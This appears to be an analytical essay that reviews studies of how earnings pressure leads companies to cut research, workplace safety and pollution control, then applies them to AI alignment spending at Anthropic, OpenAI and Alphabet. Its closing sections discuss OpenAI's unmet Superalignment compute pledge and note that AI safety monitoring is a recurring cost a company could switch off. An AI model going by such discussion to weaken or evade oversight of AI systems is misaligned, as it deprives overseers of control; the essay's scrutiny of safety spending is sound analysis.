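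The study's checks are fairly reassuring. Companies that faced a sharp market fall after filing to list had resembled the others when they filed, including in the quality of their earlier patents. If the market affected research directly, its movements in the two months after a company listed or withdrew should also have predicted the company's later patents, but they did not. About 18% of the companies that withdrew listed within five years anyway, which would, if anything, make the estimated effect too small.

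### Less-cited patents, but no fewer of them

Over the five years after a company filed to go public, listing reduced how often later patents cited its patents by about 40%. The number of patents did not change. Bernstein concludes that companies moved their research towards more conventional projects.

Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, found that private companies' patents were broader, more exploratory and less reliant on existing knowledge than those of public companies. They consider stock-market investors' shorter horizons a key reason. A marketing study described in *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) found that companies introduce more innovations after listing, but less groundbreaking ones.

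A move to safer projects fits Stein's argument that myopia should be worst where outsiders see least. However, the move would not help a manager about to miss an earnings target, because a dollar of ambitious research lowers this quarter's profit as much as a dollar of routine research. Routine projects may fail less often and pay off sooner, which could help the manager meet later targets and keep their job. Bernstein's result could therefore reflect short-termism, but it isn't evidence of last-minute cuts.

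Newly listed companies also bought much of their technology. Patents from acquired companies made up almost a third of their portfolios over the five years, and these were better than the patents the companies produced themselves. In the draft, the share of companies that bought at least one other company rose from 9% before filing to 66% afterwards, compared with 10% to 24% among companies that withdrew their filings. Bernstein suggests that managers find a purchase easier to explain to shareholders than a long research project, and less likely to fail. The companies could also afford more purchases once they had listed.

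In *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Bernstein reports that patent quality also fell in software, where bringing inventions to market is comparatively cheap, and at companies that had listed expressly to pay for innovation. Having the money to bring existing inventions to market therefore does not fully explain why companies became less ambitious in their research after listing.

### Why inventors leave

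Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company if it listed. In the draft, those who left had produced more-cited patents before the filing than those who stayed. The patents of those who stayed became 48% less cited. The companies hired many new inventors, which partly made up for the loss.

Earnings pressure could drive inventors out if managers cancel their projects. But inventors may also leave because they can now sell their shares. An inventor with a $1 million stake in a private company may have no easy way to sell it. After the listing, the inventor can sell, resign and use the money to start a company. This could happen even if nobody published a profit forecast. When Google listed in 2004, it warned investors that many senior managers and key employees held fully vested options and might lack a financial reason to stay.

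A listing also reduces what inventors gain from their next idea, because the company now shares the profits among more owners. An inventor who expects a valuable idea may prefer to develop it elsewhere. Consistent with this, Bernstein found that companies that listed were more likely to generate spin-offs. If the best inventors leave for these reasons, the company's patents will get worse even if no manager cuts research.

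Bernstein's own evidence suggests that investor pressure on managers is a better explanation than employees' ability to sell their shares. In the draft, patent quality fell by 64% at companies where different people served as chief executive and chairman. Where one person held both jobs, it fell by 20%, which was not statistically significant. Inventors were more likely to leave only where the jobs were separate. A chief executive who also chairs the board is harder to dismiss and so has less to fear from investors. Staff could sell their shares at both kinds of company, so this does not easily explain the difference.

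However, Bernstein estimated the effect in each group separately and did not test whether the two effects differed by more than chance. Chief executives who also chair the board may more often be founders, and inventors may be reluctant to leave a founder for other reasons. Bernstein also had no data on what inventors were paid, so he couldn't test whether the inventors with the most shares to sell were the ones who left. Even if fear of dismissal explains the result, managers may fear a falling share price or a takeover more than a missed forecast. Newly saleable shares are the simpler explanation, at least for the departures, because they give inventors a direct reason to leave.

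The departure of inventors may not be a loss to society if they do better work at their next company. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein also notes that his results cover only what happens after a listing. The prospect of listing may encourage people to found and finance innovative companies.

### Private companies that respond faster to growth

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared public companies with private ones, most of which never apply to list, using accounts that US accounting firms had supplied to the Sageworks database. They paired each public company with a private one of similar size in the same industry, giving 11,372 annual results in each group. They assumed that private companies feel less short-term pressure because most have only a few owners, who usually manage them too.

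| Investment in fixed assets, 2002–2011 | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average, % of total assets | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Extra investment per point of sales growth, % of assets | 0.118 | 0.027 |

The second row shows how strongly companies respond to investment opportunities. When sales growth rises by ten percentage points, a private company increases its investment by about 1.2% of its assets, and a public company by about 0.3%. Private companies also invested more after their state cut its corporate tax rate, while public companies barely reacted.

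Public and private companies differ in many ways besides short-term pressure, so the most useful test compares industries by how strongly share prices react to earnings news. This reaction corresponds to *a* in Stein's model, the weight that investors give to current profit. Where prices did not react to earnings, public and private companies responded equally to investment opportunities. In industries with stronger reactions, public companies responded less, while private companies responded the same as elsewhere. Public companies also responded less if they had many transient owners or tended to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. These patterns are hard to explain if public companies invest less only because they are older or less ambitious.

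Asker and colleagues also followed companies that listed without raising new money. These companies invested more, and responded more strongly to opportunities, in the five years before listing than in the five years after. New money can't have caused that change, but the owners may have chosen to list just as growth was slowing.

The findings apply mainly to small companies. About 71% of the matched public companies came from the smallest tenth of all public companies. The largest tenth, by contrast, invested an extra 0.162% of assets per percentage point of sales growth, more than the private companies did. This exception matters because large companies do much of US research.

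The database also has no figures for research spending. Asker and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding research to the public companies' investment but not to the private companies'. The gap in responsiveness narrowed only from 0.091 to 0.082, so research is unlikely to close it, but this does not show which group spends more on research. The study does measure spending on plant, but cutting that does little to help managers meet a quarterly target.

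### More research at listed companies

A later study, *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021), used tax returns from a representative sample of US corporations. It found that public companies spent roughly 50% more on research, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. The two groups invested about equally in physical capital.

The second result conflicts with that of Asker and colleagues, and differences in the data probably explain part of the conflict. Companies are in the Sageworks data because their accountants take part, so they may not be typical of private companies. Tax returns don't have this problem, and they record research spending. The tax study is therefore the better guide to whether public companies spend less on research overall than private ones, and it suggests that they don't.

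The effect of listing on investment may also depend on the industry. Gilje and Taillard found that public natural-gas producers responded more strongly to gas prices than private ones did, while Sheen's results for chemical companies agreed with those of Asker and colleagues. Asker and colleagues argue that the findings are compatible because short-term pressure distorts investment more in some industries than in others.

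But listing may not cause the extra research at public companies, since a company with an expensive research programme has a good reason to sell shares to the public. An earlier version of the tax study, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), deals with part of this problem by following the same companies over time. The companies devoted more of their investment to research after listing and less after going private. Lasting differences between companies can't explain these changes, but the companies may have listed because they were about to expand their research.

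Public companies can spend more on research than private ones and still cut it under earnings pressure. Feldman and colleagues found that public companies' lead in research shrank, but did not disappear, when shareholders put more pressure on earnings. Suppose a private company spends $10 million on research and a similar public one spends $15 million, in line with their estimate. If earnings pressure then makes the public company cut $2 million, it still spends $3 million more than the private one, so comparing the two would not reveal the cut.

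The tax results are also compatible with Bernstein's, because a newly listed company may spend more on research but choose safer projects or lose the inventors who would have made the best use of the money.

### Private companies that publish their accounts

Some private companies have sold bonds to the public, so they must file the same reports with the SEC as listed companies. *The Influence Of Public Equity Ownership On Earnings Management* (Kim, 2014) compares 882 of them with 5,805 listed companies from 1987 to 2009. Because both groups publish accounts, this comparison comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of having traded shares.

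Kim applied Roychowdhury's formulas to companies that had avoided a loss or a fall in profit by less than 0.5% of assets. The table shows how far these companies departed from normal, compared with other companies.

| Abnormal amount, % of assets | Private with public bonds | Listed | Is the difference between the groups significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | +0.3 | −0.7* | Yes |
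| Production costs | −0.2 | +1.3* | Yes |
| Discretionary spending | −2.5* | −1.4* | No |

An asterisk marks an amount that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Low cash flow and high production costs suggest that listed companies offered discounts and overproduced, while the private companies showed no sign of either. But discretionary spending was low in both groups, and if anything lower at the private companies. In the 2003 survey, private companies were about as willing as public ones to say they would cut this spending.

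If the stock market were the main reason for such cuts, listed companies should have cut more than private ones. But Kim's estimates are imprecise. By a rough calculation from the reported test, the difference could have been anywhere from listed companies cutting about 1% of assets more than private ones to cutting about 3% of assets less. Research is also only part of discretionary spending and may follow a different pattern. Siriviriyakul's objection about lasting differences between companies applies here too.

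The pressure on private companies to report a profit may have come from lenders rather than shareholders. The private companies had more debt, and only those with weak credit ratings spent significantly less than normal, by 2.9% of assets. These companies may have cut spending to report a profit that would reassure bondholders, or because they were short of cash. Kim also found that private companies discounted and overproduced mainly to avoid a loss, the target that matters most to lenders.

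A listing changes a company's owners, its cash, its staff's wealth and its ability to buy technology all at once, so a fall in research afterwards is not by itself evidence that managers were chasing a target. Stronger evidence would be that newly listed companies cut research mainly when they were about to miss a forecast narrowly, and restored it when they were not. Bernstein's five-year averages are too coarse to show this pattern, and patents reflect a cut only after a delay.

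## Worker injuries and pollution at companies under earnings pressure

Companies rarely publish what they spend on preventing accidents or pollution, so researchers cannot look for cuts in the accounts as they do with research spending. But many US workplaces have had to report their injuries and toxic releases to regulators. If managers cut prevention to reach an earnings target, injuries and releases should rise in years when a company only just reaches it.

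Data on injuries and pollution also help to test Jensen's argument that managers under pressure cut waste. If a safety programme was useless, cancelling it should not lead to more injuries.

Recorded injuries and pollution can rise even when a company has not cut hidden investment. Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers normally records 37 injuries a year. That number would rise to about 41 if the company cut training and each task became 12% riskier. It would rise by about as much without any cut if staff did 12% more work at the same risk per task, or if the share of injuries recorded rose from 80% to 90%.

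### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) uses data on injuries serious enough to need time off or professional medical attention, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual factories, warehouses and other sites. The sample contains more than 35,000 annual records for 2002 to 2011, from sites belonging to 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel excluded financial and regulated companies.

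They sorted the sites into four groups, according to whether the parent company's earnings per share missed analysts' forecast widely, just missed it, met it or beat it by up to two cents, or beat it by more. The median site had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees when the parent met or just beat the forecast, compared with 3.69 in the other three groups combined.

The raw gap in injury rates is about 15%, but part of it could reflect which companies end up in the group. A company that earns 20 cents a share is much more likely to land within two cents of its forecast than one that earns $5. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher. Their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), puts the gap at roughly 12%. At a site with 500 employees, that means about two extra injuries a year.

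Heavier workloads can't easily explain the gap, because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts were presumably at least as busy, yet their workers had fewer injuries. Analysts also don't seem to make workplaces more dangerous in general. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed.

### Heavier workloads or less spending on safety

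Caskey and Ozel suggest that staff work faster or longer to reach earnings targets, and that companies spend less on training and supervision. They found some support for both.

Output per employee was higher at companies that just met forecasts. At these companies, 10% more output per employee went with about 1% more injuries, relative to other companies. At that rate, output per employee would have to more than double to account for a 12% gap in injuries, so either it is too crude a measure of workload or workload explains only a small part of the gap. Extra injuries from faster work would still be a harm caused by chasing the target, but they would not be evidence that managers had cut hidden investment.

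The evidence on safety spending is indirect. Caskey and Ozel used discretionary spending per employee as a proxy for it, and found that injuries rose as this spending fell below normal at companies that just met forecasts. Only part of discretionary spending goes on safety, and many of the costs of keeping a factory safe, such as machine maintenance, normally count as production costs, so this measure leaves them out. Siriviriyakul's doubts about estimates of normal spending also apply here. The study is good evidence that workers were injured more often, but much weaker evidence that safety budgets fell.

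It is also unclear whether managers meant to take the risk. In their summary, Caskey and Ozel describe managers and workers losing sight of safety as a target approaches. But in the university's press release, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017), Ozel suggested that managers sometimes "might decide to risk injuries".

Two studies described by UCLA Anderson Review make it more likely that the pressure comes from senior managers. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that sites within easy reach of headquarters normally had fewer workplace violations than harder-to-reach sites, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. Raghunandan (2021) found that companies that just met or beat expectations were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, which includes refusing overtime pay and making staff under-report their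 hours. Unpaid overtime fits the workload explanation, though a company might also withhold pay to save money.

The closest thing to a replication is a 2018 working paper, which found worse safety at companies that were at risk of missing their earnings target and also faced a higher tax bill. A higher tax bill adds to the earnings pressure for a reason that may be unrelated to conditions at the plant. But it also leaves the company with less cash, and Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) had found more injuries at companies that were short of cash or had more debt.

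### Unions, insurance and government contracts

The link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker where injuries cost the company more or workers had more influence. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at sites with a large union presence, which is roughly half the gap of about 12%. Rates were 4.8% lower in states where employers pay high premiums to insure workers against injury. They were also lower at companies that depended on government contracts, since governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records.

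One would expect these differences if managers weigh the savings from neglecting safety against the cost of injuries. The differences also count against the idea that these companies simply had more orders to fill, because insurance premiums do not reduce a factory's workload.

However, employers record the injuries themselves, and a company that could lose a government contract or pay a higher premium has a reason to leave injuries unrecorded as well as to prevent them. Underreporting is less likely to explain the union result, because a union would probably make workers more willing to report injuries. If managers under earnings pressure discourage reporting, the true gap is larger than 12%. Caskey and Ozel suspect that the full problem is much larger than they found, because the data also omit minor injuries and mental illness.

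### Toxic releases

US factories above a certain size must report their releases of some 400 toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. *Silent Skies* (Thomas, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2022 study by the same four researchers. The earlier study used these reports to look for cuts in pollution control at 4,518 plants belonging to 559 companies from 1994 to 2018.

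In years when a company met the analyst forecast or beat it by up to two cents, it released about 15% more toxic chemicals than in its other years, after adjusting for changes in its industry. For the median company, that is about 6,600 pounds a year. The researchers compared each company with itself, so lasting differences between clean and dirty companies can't explain the increase.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers' main method gives less weight to changes at companies that release very little pollution. Without that adjustment, the increase was about 25% per company but only 8% per plant, and the plant figure was barely significant at the 5% level.

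Pollution control is convenient to cut because most of its cost comes from running equipment, not buying it. Switching off a filter immediately saves power, materials and labour. In a 2005 government survey, US plants spent over six times as much operating their pollution controls as they deducted in depreciation on them.

The chipmaker Texas Instruments narrowly met its earnings forecast in 2009, but not in any of the six surrounding years. That year it released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride. Plants can remove this gas with scrubbers, which they can turn off and on again, but nobody outside the company knows whether it turned its scrubbers off. Treating the extra gas would have cost about $132 million, or ten cents a share, at an estimated $20.6 million a ton. The researchers inferred the cost per ton from figures for Intel, another chipmaker, and caution that it may not apply to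 Texas Instruments.

### Ruling out busier plants

A factory that makes more goods will usually earn more and pollute more, even if its managers cut nothing. The researchers could test this explanation better than Caskey and Ozel, because the EPA also collects data on changes in each plant's output.

| At companies that just met the forecast | Compared with their other years |
|---|---|
| Toxic releases | About 15% higher |
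| Plant output | No reliable change |
| Cost of goods sold, relative to sales | Lower |
| Research, advertising and overheads, relative to sales | No reliable change |

Pollution releases rose although output did not, so extra production is an unlikely cause. Companies that beat the earnings forecast by more than two cents, or missed it widely, did not release more than companies that narrowly missed it, which supports the same conclusion.

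The study's closest evidence on spending is the fall in the cost of goods sold, which includes the cost of running pollution controls. This does not measure pollution-control spending itself, because cheaper materials or higher prices would also lower the ratio. However, releases increased only at companies whose costs vary easily with activity, which are best able to save money quickly by switching something off.

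These companies did not reliably cut research in the years when they just met forecasts (last row of the table), whereas Terry found slower research growth at companies that just met theirs. But the pollution study included only companies with polluting plants, and it used the last forecasts before the announcement, while Terry used early ones. The link with pollution weakened steadily when the researchers tried forecasts from earlier in the year. Perhaps managers cut whatever harms the company least, which for a chemical company may be pollution control instead of research.

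### Pollution that nobody is watching

The pollution data allow a rough test of Stein's prediction that managers make the deepest cuts where outsiders are least able to see them. Factories report most toxic releases themselves, up to six months after the year ends, but state agencies measure lead, ozone and sulphur dioxide in the air every hour or every day. The researchers found no increase in releases of these three pollutants at companies that just met forecasts, although the estimates for lead and ozone are less precise because fewer companies release them. The companies did release more of other chemicals, but only into the air, where releases are harder to trace than in rivers or on land.

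In *Gone with the wind*, Liu, Shen and colleagues did find that Chinese companies under earnings pressure between 2003 and 2012 emitted more sulphur dioxide relative to their activity. The effect was stronger where monitoring and enforcement were weak. It appeared only at companies controlled by the central government, and local environmental officials have difficulty policing these companies. Private Chinese companies, the closest equivalent to American ones, showed no increase.

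In the US data, companies with higher environmental ratings released less pollution overall but increased their releases by more when they just met an earnings forecast. The same was true of companies with more shareholders who favoured green investments. Within companies, the increase was larger at plants with cleaner records. The researchers think that a good record lets a company pollute more for a year without attracting regulators or bad publicity. But the pattern may arise simply because they measured increases in roughly percentage terms, and an extra 1,000 pounds is a much larger percentage at a clean plant than at a dirty one.

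### Carbon emissions, birds and recalls

Maeckle (2024), in *Short-termist Carbon Emissions*, applied Terry's method to the greenhouse gases reported by 493 companies from 2006 to 2019. Carbon emissions grew 4.7 percentage points faster at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it. Emissions relative to sales grew 4.3 points faster, so higher sales don't fully explain the gap. The gap lasted into the following year and then faded. When Maeckle included companies whose emissions a data provider had estimated, the gap shrank, and the gap relative to sales was no longer significant.

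Maeckle states that he infers cuts in carbon reduction efforts from the emissions themselves, and that the gap is not the causal effect of earnings pressure. The inference also calls for caution because companies reduce carbon emissions largely by buying new equipment, and postponing such a purchase adds little to this year's profit. Managers who needed a few more cents of earnings per share would have to cut running costs, such as maintenance, and Maeckle has no data on those.

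He also adapts Terry's model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Without penalties for missing forecasts, emissions would fall by 2.19% and profits by 0.43%, or about $84 of lost profit per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. He cites a preferred estimate of climate damage of $178 a ton, so society would gain. Shareholders would lose, partly because of an assumption about managers, as in Terry's published model. Here the assumption is that managers dislike emissions and would spend too much on reducing them.

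All these studies except the newest rely on what companies report about themselves. In *Silent Skies*, Thomas and colleagues used millions of birdwatchers' records from 2002 to 2018. Near plants that release toxic chemicals, they found 2.4% fewer birds and 0.5% fewer species in quarters when the owner met its earnings target. Birdwatchers have no stake in a company's earnings, so their records are a useful check on the factories' own figures. The decline was larger where the chemicals were more toxic, and among small birds and those that live in the area all year, a pattern that noise from a busier plant would not obviously produce.

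The timing is harder to interpret. The decline had begun by the second month of the quarter, so managers would have had to act well before they knew the final result. Two years later, the decline had only partly reversed. If plants soon turned their equipment back on, the birds must have been slow to return, or something else had changed around those plants.

*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, published in *Management Science*, reports more frequent product recalls at companies that appeared to have changed their operations to meet earnings targets. Recalls are a less direct measure of the harm from cuts than injuries are, because a defective product may reach customers long before a recall and the company often has some say in the timing.

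Researchers can detect a 12% rise in injuries with this method because injuries are common, but they could miss a doubling in the risk of a very rare accident. Suppose that skipping maintenance doubles a factory's yearly chance of a fatal explosion, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that 600 factories skip it every year. Over 25 years, those factories would be expected to have 3 explosions instead of 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

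## How far the evidence applies to AI alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend. Like safety training or a pollution filter, it costs money now, and much of its benefit is preventing harm. Managers who cut such spending to meet an earnings target might cut alignment research too. But the studies of injuries, pollution and research budgets cover hundreds or thousands of ordinary companies, while only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most advanced AI systems.

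### What the companies disclose

US accounting rules require listed companies to disclose their total research spending, but not how much of it goes to alignment. Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta can therefore comply without disclosing their alignment spending, or how many people and how much computing power they assign to it.

Any alignment budget that companies did report would depend on what they counted. According to Anthropic's web page *Alignment*, the company's alignment team studies the risks of AI models and also develops Claude's persona, the character that customers interact with. A company that counted both kinds of work would report a larger budget than one that counted only the study of risks, even if the two had identical staff.

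OpenAI did once give a number, though for computing power rather than money. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July, so even if the company had kept the promise in full, the share of its computing power going to the effort would have shrunk as it bought more chips.

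### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

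One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which the table compares with the New Yorker's figure, assuming that both percentages refer to the same total.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Would 1%–2% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | No |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | No |
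| 1% or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1%–2% | Yes, but 14%–17% would be due in the last year |

OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still honoring the pledge. The original announcement partly supports the company-wide reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing for aligning AI much smarter than people, and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Counting that additional work towards the 20% would be a loose reading of the pledge. The four years end in July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI could still meet it. Outsiders can't check without a breakdown of the company's computing by purpose.

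Kahn's account mentions no profit or revenue target behind the refusals. One source said the shortage had existed from the start, and five others said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then rehired him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, so the team lost the person best able to argue for its share of the chips. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure. But OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, so stock-market investors were not judging its quarterly results.

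The case is therefore good evidence that a company can deprive alignment research of resources, but poor evidence that earnings targets cause it to do so. Direct evidence of that cause would be a document or testimony stating that managers withheld the chips to meet a financial target.

By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left since Sutskever and Leike resigned, including a co-founder, John Schulman. Resignations reduce a team's costs even if nobody decided to save money, so a fall in a company's alignment spending wouldn't by itself show that managers had cut it.

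### Anthropic's finances before its listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It added its third-quarter results a week later and listed on 19 November. The revenue and operating figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the growth rates and margins from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

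| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11,555 million | $16,956 million |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches its staff's charitable donations.

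Whether Anthropic was close to breaking even depends on which measure of profit investors use. The operating loss was $0.6 billion, which would have been a small gap for a manager who wanted to reach zero. The adjusted figure, which leaves out the donation charges and staff pay in shares, was a profit of about $2.5 billion, so there would have been no gap to close. The net loss, mostly caused by a rise in the value of some notes that investors can convert into shares, was $23.3 billion, which would have been too large a gap to close.

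Anthropic's choices suggest that it was not trying hard to break even. A company about to list has good reason to show a profit, and Anthropic could have come close by renting less computing at short notice, but it rented the computers and reported the loss. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the two quarters, slightly more than the operating loss. Keeping prices high would not necessarily have closed the gap, because lower prices may have brought in extra customers. But a company that cuts prices while it is losing money is probably more concerned with growth than with this quarter's profit.

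Investors seem to have the same priority. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the first filing, that Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4% on news of third-quarter revenue, even though revenue had grown by about 45% in three months. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known the company was having a difficult quarter. This fits Stein's view that managers of start-ups gain little by inflating current profit, although they may gain a lot by inflating current growth.

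### A $50 million alignment budget

Suppose Anthropic spent $50 million in the third quarter on alignment researchers' pay and other costs, leaving computing aside for now. The figure is invented because the company does not have to publish a real one.

| Compared with | Amount | $50 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16,956 million | 0.3% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | 9% |
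| Donation-matching charges | $2.0 billion | 2.5% |
| Short-term computing | $5.0 billion | 1% |

If managers had cancelled all alignment research for the quarter, the operating loss would still have been $517 million. They would have needed to cancel more than 11 such budgets to break even. Renting 1% less computing at short notice would have saved as much as dismissing the whole team, and would have avoided severance pay and public resignations.

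The budget is also small in earnings per share. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares had risen 17% from their offer price of $83, which implies that there were about 18 billion shares. Ignoring tax, $50 million is about 0.3 cents a share. Four cents a share, which would have closed most of the misses in Payne and Thomas's data, would be about $720 million at Anthropic.

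Cutting a small budget can still decide whether a company meets its earnings target if it would otherwise fall slightly short. But Anthropic's operating result moved by $1.5 billion between the second and third quarters. If the result had been equally likely to land anywhere in that range, the chance of a loss of $50 million or less would have been only about 3%. Even in such a quarter, managers would have to choose to cut alignment research rather than any other cost they could trim.

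Managers are unlikely to single out alignment research for cuts, because its budget is small. But a company that needs to save money quickly may freeze hiring everywhere, and an alignment team would then lose posts along with every other team.

### Adding the computing

Alignment researchers run experiments on large models, so chips could easily cost more than salaries. The next table keeps the $50 million and adds a hypothetical share of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing. The 2% share is the upper end of what OpenAI's team reportedly received, and the 20% share is what OpenAI pledged.

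| Share of short-term computing used for alignment | Computing cost | Total alignment cost | Share of the $567 million operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $50 million | 9% |
| 2% | $100 million | $150 million | 26% |
| 5% | $250 million | $300 million | 53% |
| 10% | $500 million | $550 million | 97% |
| 20% | $1,000 million | $1,050 million | 185% |

If alignment work used 10% of the computing counted in the table, managers could have almost reached break-even by stopping it for a quarter. The table leaves out the computing Anthropic has under long-term contracts, so the same percentages of its total computing would cost more. When computing costs are included, whether alignment is too small to be worth cutting depends on its share of computing, which outsiders do not know.

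But cutting alignment researchers' computing saves money only if the company pays for less computing overall. It can let a short-term rental lapse, but under a multi-year contract it owes the agreed amount whoever uses the chips. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Nolan reports that it intends to replace short-term computing with this cheaper long-term capacity. As it does so, taking chips away from alignment researchers will save less money.

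Managers would then gain by moving chips from research to paying customers. If Anthropic had moved $500 million worth of computing this way in the third quarter and earned $500 million of revenue from it, revenue would have grown by 51% instead of 47%. Moving $50 million worth would have added 0.4 percentage points. This works only if customers want more computing than the company can supply, which is presumably true of a company that pays high prices for computing at short notice.

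The example makes it harder to separate earnings pressure from competition for computing. If investors judge a company by its growth, and computing limits growth, then every chip used for alignment reduces that growth, even if no manager is thinking about a profit target.

### Comparing the conditions

In the studies of other companies, managers had a reason to cut and a way to do it. The next table compares their situation with Anthropic's and with that of a profitable parent company such as Alphabet.

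| Condition | Anthropic | Profitable parent |
|---|---|---|
| The company is near a target that investors watch | For growth, probably; for profit, not yet | Yes, in most quarters |
| The spending lowers profit at once | Yes, for staff and rented computing | Yes for staff, less so for computers it owns |
| The item is large enough to close a gap | Only if computing counts | Seldom, unless the gap is very small |
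| Outsiders can't see the cut | Mostly | Mostly |
| Managers gain from a high share price now | Yes, but their jobs are safer than usual | Yes |
| The benefit comes later | For some of the work | For some of the work |

In the third quarter, analysts had no earlier results from Anthropic as a listed company on which to base forecasts. They will now publish forecasts, and investors will compare each new set of results with them. Anthropic may therefore become more like the companies in the studies as its growth slows and its profit becomes easier to predict. Evidence from a fast-growing company's first few quarters on the market could be too reassuring.

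A profitable parent company already has an analyst consensus for its earnings per share, and large companies usually report earnings close to it. Cutting alignment research would help such a company meet the consensus only if the savings were large enough. With tax at 21%, a $50 million cut adds $39.5 million to profit. That is a third of a cent per share at a parent with 12 billion shares, but 1.6 cents at one with 2.5 billion, enough to turn a narrow miss into meeting the consensus. The temptation to cut therefore depends partly on the number of shares, which has nothing to do with safety. But a parent of either size could also cut advertising, travel and many other research projects, most of which have fewer people to defend them publicly.

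The accounting is different for a parent that owns its data centres. It deducts the cost of its chips over several years, like the factory equipment in the earlier example, so cancelling an experiment does not reduce this year's depreciation and saves mostly electricity. But the parent can earn money by renting out the idle chips. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud computing, according to Rijo. Google's own researchers, including those working on alignment, therefore use computing that the company might be able to sell.

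### Could outsiders see a cut?

OpenAI's 20% pledge to Superalignment was public and prominent, but the shortage came to light only when people resigned. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. If outsiders could not check that pledge, they would have little chance of noticing an unannounced budget fall from, say, 6% to 4%.

Companies have since made some safety work easier to follow. Anthropic, for example, sets itself dated safety goals and publishes the outcomes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and for that method to work at least as well as its programme of paying outsiders to find them. A missed date would be visible and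 embarrassing, which should protect the staff working towards it. But the company chooses the goals and can change them, and the published record covers results rather than spending.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess on site how well aligned the company's models are and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. These assessors may well notice if a model gets worse, but they could not yet measure the effect of cutting research that would have helped with a model three years from now.

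The pollution studies suggest what might happen when outsiders can see some safety work but not the rest. At American companies that just met forecasts, researchers found an increase in the pollution that factories reported themselves but not in the pollution that state agencies measured. Managers under pressure at an AI company would similarly have reason to protect the work that assessors check and the goals with published dates, and they could cut open-ended research instead.

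### The case for expecting cuts

The injury and pollution studies are the closest match to AI alignment in who bears the harm. Workers and neighbours bore most of it, so managers could save money without shareholders losing as much as society did. A badly aligned AI system can also harm people who own no shares in the company that made it. Even managers who served their shareholders perfectly would spend less on preventing that harm than outsiders would want, and pressure to meet a target would reduce that spending further.

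An AI company can also stop some safety spending as easily as a factory can turn off its pollution controls. The clearest example is monitoring, in which software checks what a model is doing while it works. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. On $1 billion of covered computing, that is $200 million, which a company would start saving as soon as it switched the monitoring off. The pollution results apply best to monitoring because its cost is large, recurring and easy to stop, although monitoring is not alignment research.

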